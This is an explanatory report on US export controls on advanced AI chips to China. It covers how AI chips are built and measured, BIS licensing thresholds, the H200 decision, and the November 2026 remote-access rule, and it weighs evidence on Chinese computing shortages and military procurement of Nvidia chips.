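# US export controls on advanced AI chips and the claim that Chinese rivals could supply the market anyway

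## AI chips, the companies that make them and the American controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and much of the machinery for making them. These restrictions are export controls, which are legal limits on what may leave a country, for whom and for what use. They are meant to slow China's progress in advanced AI and its military uses, and they most affect Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the design of such chips. Nvidia and some US officials have argued that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, can make enough comparable chips to make the controls pointless or even harmful. In December 2025 President Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip that the United States had ever approved for export there. McGuire (2025),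 a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who opposed the decision, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that concern about Huawei was part of the reason for it.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all of its computation consists of multiplying and adding them in large tables. A laptop's central processor can handle any kind of task but does few operations at once. An AI chip is much less versatile, but it does many thousands of multiplications at the same time.

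Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). They then calculate the error in those predictions and how a small change to each parameter would reduce it, adjust the parameters and go on to the next batch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, but in practice sustains perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 475 years, and 10,000 chips working together would need between two and three weeks.

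Memory is the other reason for using many chips. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes up 200 gigabytes, more than the 141 gigabytes on an H200, and training requires several times that much additional memory for working values. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which must exchange results at every step, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 chips work as a unit. Huawei connects 384 of its Ascend 910C chips in a system called CloudMatrix 384.

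When McGuire wrote, the biggest data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to about 275,000 H200s. By McGuire's figures, the computing power used in a leading training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, it grows almost eighteenfold in two years, so a stock of chips that was ample for one leading run would be small for a leading run two years later.

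Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its parameters, but the chips must read them from memory for each new token. If engineers compress the 100-billion-parameter model to one byte per parameter so that it fits on a single H200, the chip must read 100 gigabytes for every token. The H200's memory delivers about 4,800 gigabytes a second, which limits the chip to about 48 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators can produce more tokens in total by using each read to serve many users, but a service with millions of users still needs thousands of chips. Comparing two AI chips therefore requires looking at both arithmetic speed and memory speed.

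### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs the H200 as a set of files that describe billions of transistors and the wiring between them, and other companies manufacture the chip. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Ascend chips in much the same way. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, from February 2026, lists the American chip designer AMD and the in-house chip teams of Alphabet, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu among its competitors.

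A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures the chip from the design files. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for the H200. It builds up layers of circuitry on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An AI chip may contain one or several dies. The H200's die measures about eight square centimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer. The share of dies that work is called the yield. At a yield of 80 percent, sixty dies give 48 good ones, while at 30 percent they give 18 for almost the same spending on materials and machine time. Larger dies tend to have lower yields because a bigger area is more likely to contain a flaw.

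Foundries name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller one still means denser and more efficient circuits. TSMC makes the H200 at a 5-nanometre-class node. In December 2025, McGuire placed China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), at 7 nanometres, the node of Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020. McGuire attributed the lag to American and allied limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment.

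Huawei cannot simply take its designs to Taiwan instead, because US rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foundries abroad. (TSMC did make a large stock of Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of those rules.)

A die of this kind is of little use without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor, where short, dense wiring can feed it data quickly enough for large models. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, both of South Korea, and from the American company Micron. China's main maker of the type of memory used in these stacks is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes a report that China's share of the world memory market rose from virtually zero to 5 percent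 in five years. That figure covers memory chips in general. HBM is harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the dies, stack them and run thousands of vertical connections through them, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack.

A packaging plant mounts the processor die and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring and seals them into a single component, which customers buy as a chip. Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS method for this step. An H200 contains one processor die and six memory stacks, while Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies. Assemblers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the finished chips into servers. The owner of a data centre installs the servers and provides networking, cooling and a large amount of electricity.

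The scarcest input limits how many AI chips a company can finish. A shortage of memory holds down output even when dies are plentiful, and a poor yield does the same even when memory is plentiful. Estimates also differ depending on whether they count dies or finished chips. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so a million dies make at most half a million 910Cs.

### Who sets the controls, and what a licence is

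The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under that act. It keeps a list of controlled items, and a company that wants to send one of them to a restricted destination must first obtain a licence, which permits a particular exporter to ship particular goods to a particular customer, often with conditions. BIS also publishes how it will review applications. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means officials weigh each application on its merits.

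Besides its list of controlled goods, BIS has an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for items others may buy freely. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. Other rules restrict what Americans may do for certain Chinese chip factories. Still others cover goods made outside the United States, so BIS can forbid a factory in Taiwan to fill a Chinese order.

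BIS can move quickly because the 2018 act lets it impose changes without the notice and public comment that most American regulations require, according to the text of a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). The government can also tell a single company that a product now needs a licence, as it has done with Nvidia more than once. Even with a licence, a sale may not go ahead, because the Chinese government can keep the goods out or discourage its companies from buying them. Nvidia's annual report describes a market in which the company needs the consent of both governments.

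### The controls since 2022

- August 2022: The US government required a licence for sales to China and Russia of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its strongest AI chips.

- 7 October 2022: BIS issued the first general controls, on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment limits took effect that day, the limits on Americans' work for Chinese factories on 12 October and the limits on chips on 21 October.

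- October 2023: A revision brought in more chips, among them the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China to fit within the 2022 limits. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies outside China with a Chinese parent.

- December 2024: The United States tightened the controls again and restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory as a separate product.

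- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

- 9 April 2025: The government informed Nvidia that the H20, a weakened version of the H200 for the Chinese market, now needed a licence. NVIDIA (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments as a result.

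- August 2025: The government granted licences for some H20 sales to China. Officials said they expected to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue, though no published regulation required it. Nvidia's sales under these licences came to only about $60 million.

- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, as Fortune (2025) reported.

- 15 January 2026: A BIS rule put the decision into effect. It moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under a list of conditions.

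- February 2026: The government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200 to specific Chinese customers. When it published its annual report that month, Nvidia had earned nothing under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips over a network in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) had announced it four days earlier, with the unusual remark that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

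- 3 December 2026: The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the controls, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the only witness. Senators of both parties questioned him sharply, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the rules as a whole, but policy on finished chips has gone back and forth. The government blocked the H20, licensed it four months later, and then moved to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The January 2026 rule covered only finished chips and left in place the controls on the machines and memory that China would need to make its own. A Chinese company that wants to own advanced AI chips legally can therefore buy from Chinese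 factories or buy whichever American chips both governments allow. This raises the questions of whether those factories, and Huawei above all, can supply the chips that the United States withholds, and whether it follows that the United States should sell if they can.

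## How the export rules decide which chips may be sold

An American company that wants to sell an AI chip to China must first check whether the chip is on BIS's list of controlled goods. That depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates and how large it is. BIS has changed the test several times since 2022, usually after Nvidia designed a chip that fell just outside the controls.

### How BIS measures a chip

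The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first test for chips and also restricted goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. Under that test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, as it does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second.

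Nvidia responded with the A800, which could do arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had links to other chips of only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Its arithmetic score was more than 15,800, over three times the limit, but Chinese companies could buy it without a licence because its links were slow enough.

BIS dropped link speed from the test in October 2023. It also replaced the old arithmetic score, because exporters had complained that the word "operations" had no agreed definition. Officials accepted the point in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new measure is total processing performance (TPP):

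TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. Many chips do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both. Where the products differ, the highest counts. Manufacturers also often advertise a doubled speed that assumes many of the numbers are zero, but the formula uses the speed without this doubling.

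The 2023 revision added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area used to calculate a chip's performance density includes every processing die made with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries use at about 16 nanometres and below. Without a density measure, a company could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit on total processing performance (TPP), and leave the customer to wire them together. A small chip made on an advanced process has a high density even when its TPP is modest.

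An exporter needs permission to send a data-centre chip to China if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

BIS restricts chips that meet either of the first two conditions more tightly than the rest. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from these limits if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700.

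The figures below follow from the manufacturers' published specifications. The last column takes account of changes that BIS made in 2025 and 2026.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 limits; needs a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 | Above the 2023 limits; eligible for case-by-case review |
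| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | 6,000 | Above the 2023 limits; eligible for case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 8,000 | Above all limits; presumption of denial |

The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The next generation, Rubin, is even further above the limits. The specifications Nvidia gave in January 2026 imply a TPP of about 140,000.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just within the 2023 rule. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which controls would have applied. Its TPP is only 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia prepared two smaller chips for China at the same time. According to specifications reported then, the L20 had a density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, just below the 1,600 at which controls begin.

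TPP does not measure memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it can generate text for a single user at about five-sixths of the H200's speed if the model fits on either chip. The TPP limit therefore restricted training much more than it restricted running finished models.

In April 2025 the US government wrote to Nvidia to impose a new licence requirement. Nvidia disclosed that it covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Press reports put the new limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used cheaper memory that delivered 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under that limit.

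### The buyer and the review

Whether a chip may be sold depends on the buyer as well as the chip's specifications. China is in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo, and the licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad. A data centre in Singapore owned by a company headquartered in Beijing needs the same permission as one in Beijing. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applies despite the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

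Even an unlisted chip may need a licence if the exporter knows that it will go to a military user or into a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a supercomputer by its total speed and the space it occupies. Building a listed chip into a larger product does not exempt it from the controls. When a company complained in 2023 that one such chip could bring a whole civilian computer under control, BIS replied that the rule was meant to stop exporters from evading the controls by building listed chips into other products.

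For chips in the lower class, the exporter can often just notify BIS 25 days before a planned shipment to China, and BIS either lets the sale proceed or demands a full licence application. Chips in the upper class for data centres need a licence from the start. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, and few companies will plan production around a sale they expect to be refused.

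Before January 2026, BIS already reviewed some goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories case by case, including goods for which an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function. So the idea that a foreign substitute weakens the case for refusing a license was in the regulations before anyone applied it to the H200.

### The terms for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy but not the list of controlled chips. Exporting the H200 to China still requires a licence. But a chip now qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

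BIS appears to have set these limits to fit products already on the market. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X falls only about 80 points under the TPP ceiling. Blackwell chips are well above it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, with about half the computing power of the B300. That would give it a TPP of around 30,000, which is also above the ceiling.

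The rule also makes it hard to design a new chip to fit under the ceiling. According to its summary, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The operative paragraphs don't repeat that condition, but they contain a quantity limit with a similar effect. The total TPP of a product a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers since launch. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s for use in the United States by the time it applied, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. On a plain reading, this excludes the H20, although it is much weaker than the H200.

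Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer, including orders for the exporter's other advanced chips. It must also certify that the exports will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce comparable or better chips for American users. The second promise is hard to check, because TSMC makes the H200 and many other advanced chips on the same class of process node and decides how to divide its capacity.

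An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It measures total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, and it may test a sample from each batch. The testing guards against a company shipping chips that are faster than its licence allows.

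The checks on customers are more elaborate but depend more on trust. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the site's physical security and how the Chinese customer screens its users. If the customer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list the expected remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The customer also may not pass the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Much of this information must come from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of it by whatever method it chooses, but no independent inspector checks the data centre, as one does the chip.

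The more lenient licensing treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, or sent one to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of denial would still apply. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get permission for an H200 in China than for one abroad.

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 percent share. Trump imposed this charge, which is not in the BIS rule, in a proclamation on 14 January 2026. It is an import tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) also describes the charge as a tariff. The chips arrive from Taiwan, incur the tariff, go through testing and leave for China. The government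 probably used an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application.

### Machines, memory and foreign factories

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may try to make one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore controls goods that Chinese companies need but China does not produce, which it called "key gateway items" in 2023. Officials acknowledged at the same time that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity to fill the gap.

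Chipmaking equipment is the largest group. BIS requires licences for listed machines, such as those that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and for many unlisted goods bound for an advanced Chinese factory. For processors, "advanced" means a node of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or the use of three-dimensional transistors. For flash storage, it means 128 layers or more. For working memory, it originally meant a circuit spacing of 18 nanometres or less, but BIS later switched to measures such as the size of each memory cell. American citizens and residents also need permission to help such a factory, even if all its machines are foreign. These rules are meant to keep Chinese foundries from reaching finer nodes and from adding production lines at the nodes they have reached.

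Chinese factories could replace American tools with Japanese or Dutch ones, so the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls. It also relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended that claim to more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight entries to its control list and revised eight more, covering equipment, memory and related software.

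Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, which would be hard to run without foreign machines. The companies used to have standing permission to bring in equipment. That permission has expired, and Introl reports that each company now holds a licence it must renew every year.

The same December 2024 rule introduced the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS divides a stack's bandwidth by its area and requires a licence above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The control covers the South Korean manufacturers because they use American technology. It applies to memory sold separately, not to stacks already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM while Huawei could not legally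 buy the same stacks for its Ascend chips.

BIS can stop foreign foundries from making restricted chips for Chinese designers because nearly all advanced foundries use American equipment and design software. It has gone further with particular firms, adding the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List in October 2023. Foundries have since needed a licence to supply them with chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes.

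A foundry doesn't always know who the final customer is or what the chip will be used for. After TSMC made Ascend dies for Huawei through an intermediary, the Bureau of Industry and Security shifted the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can set this presumption aside if the designer has an authorised status or is on an approved list, which includes companies such as Apple and AMD.

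Otherwise the foundry or an approved packaging company has to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The H200 has about 80 billion. A transistor count suits this purpose better than TPP because a factory can estimate it from the chip itself, without relying on the designer's account of its performance.

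In November 2026 BIS restricted the ways of overcoming the presumption. Morrison Foerster explain that some of them now depend on where the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Chinese designers will therefore find it harder to get TSMC to make even a supposedly harmless chip.

In May 2025 BIS also warned companies that using Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risked breaking American export law, with penalties up to imprisonment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). BIS believed those chips were probably designed or made with American technology and without the necessary licence.

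### Renting chips in other countries

All these rules concern goods, but a company can use a chip without possessing it. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The rules therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in a country to which the chips could not be shipped, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

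*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts the rental of computing power by controlling the chips used to provide it, rather than by classifying rental as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located, and BIS will review applications case by case.

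"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million across all the chips. By the figures in the table, that is about 758 H200s or 200 B300s. Two hundred B300s would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The training run described earlier, which 10,000 H200s could finish in under three weeks, would take 758 of them about seven and a half months. A cluster at the threshold has enough computing power for research and modest commercial services, but not for training a leading model in a reasonable time.

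An operator can't get around the limit just by dividing chips between buildings. BIS counts linked data centres as one if they work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Renting from several truly separate data centres may still be possible, since each would have its own allowance. That would help little with training, where chips must constantly exchange results, but it could help with running finished models, because each site can serve its own users.

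The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre in Europe that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before it transferred enough of them to a Chinese customer. Another clause removes the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba both run such systems on a very large scale, so the effect of this exemption will depend largely on how strictly BIS separates that work from training language models.

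The rule also adds a licence requirement for exports to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will end up with forbidden buyers. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their standing in the control system.

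News reports and law firms have dated the rule to both 16 November, when BIS filed the text for public inspection, and 19 November, when the Federal Register published it and it took effect. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule on 16 November as issued "today". The licence requirement applies to new shipments from 19 November, with some relief for goods already on their way.

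Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to the supply of new chips, which is consistent with a rule that works through hardware. The rule also contains statements about whether earlier rental arrangements were lawful, which Morrison Foerster call significant but contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the text.

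### Bills that would limit BIS's discretion

BIS can raise or lower any of these limits without a vote in Congress, and the decision on the H200 led some members to try to change that. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat AI chip sales somewhat like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. It then still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

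The SAFE Chips Act comes closer to setting a performance limit in law. Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced it a few days before Trump's announcement on the H200. For 30 months, it would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already obtain. That would have prevented the January rule. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, but BIS included a similar condition in its terms for the H200 a month later.

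The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl. The bill would extend export control law to the remote use of chips, so BIS could regulate chip rentals directly rather than through the sale or transfer of the chips.

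## Why the United States withholds chips, and the objections

The security argument for the controls is that fewer advanced chips leave China with less aggregate compute, which is the number of its chips multiplied by the performance of each. Chinese developers would then train weaker models or fewer of them, and could serve fewer users. With weaker models, China's armed forces and intelligence agencies would benefit less from AI, or benefit later than their American counterparts.

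In October 2022, the US government said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to make chips for uses contrary to American national security. CSIS describes broader aims behind that stated purpose, including impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing in general. The controls achieve the stated purpose if they deny China's military something it needs, but they achieve the broader aims if the United States stays ahead, regardless of who in China would have used the chips.

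### From chips to computing power

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, contains the newest national figures. Using customs records and estimates of Chinese production, Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share was even lower in an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which counted computing power by owner and left out smuggled chips. By that count, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time.

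The gap is even wider between the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

The controls probably account for a good part of this difference, but nobody has measured how much. Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably own fewer chips even if they could buy freely. But Chinese buyers have bought smuggled chips and rented others abroad on a large scale, which they would have little reason to do if the legal market met their needs.

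### Whether Chinese developers are short of computing power

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, has publicly said that it lacks chips. When it released its V4 model in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing power left it with very little capacity to serve the larger version, V4-Pro, Gizchina reported. DeepSeek expected the shortage to last until the second half of the year, when, according to the South China Morning Post, Huawei would ship large numbers of its new "supernodes", which link many Ascend chips to work as one machine. DeepSeek's statement is good evidence of a shortage, because a company gains little by telling customers that it can't serve them. But it is weaker evidence about training, since it concerns running a finished model.

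DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to meeting minutes quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang put China six to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power rather than talent, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

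These remarks were leaked, and Bloomberg had not verified the posts that spread them (Fortune, 2026). But they seem to be real, because Liang then suspended a second round of fundraising, partly out of frustration that they had become public (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). Still, a founder raising money for an AI company has a reason to tell investors that resources are the bottleneck. Liang also told them that training on more Chinese chips was a priority and that Huawei might start delivering suitable ones in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

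Further evidence came in late November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Its rival Z.AI (Zhipu) had already missed the planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. Both accounts come from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

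Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, offers a fairly clear test of how much limited computing power delays Chinese developers. The company released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so on its usual schedule K4 is due around January 2027. Sources now expect it as late as the middle of 2027 and say that computing power inside China can't make up the shortfall, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳威睿, 2026). If K4 arrives in January anyway, computing power was a weaker constraint than the sources thought. Z.AI's delay is harder to interpret, since one source blamed it partly on American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from learning from their models. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size and described as a match for models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

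### How the Chinese military gets AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can benefit from American computing power by buying American chips or by buying models that Chinese companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found evidence of both in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that collects the PLA's published requests for suppliers. An earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covered thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024.

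Many of the requests are for software built on commercial models. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that used a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and had functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In October 2025 Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months.

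The controls apply to the whole country because a rule against selling chips to the PLA would not stop it from using a model that a civilian company had trained. BIS tried to address this through the H200 condition on sharing a trained model's parameters. On a plain reading, that condition would bar a Chinese company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their models. To enforce it, BIS would first have to find out which chips the company had used.

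The largest study of direct purchases is from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its researcher John Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In more than 540 of them, the buyer named a particular model of AI chip. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the counts for Nvidia's main products:

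| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. One cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. Some buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the purchases would look domestic.

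The records don't fully support the title of WireScreen's report. Suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but the documents don't record final delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) pointed out. The totals also include requests from before the controls. Still, buyers who kept requesting the same banned chips for years through a network of 374 suppliers were probably getting at least some of them.

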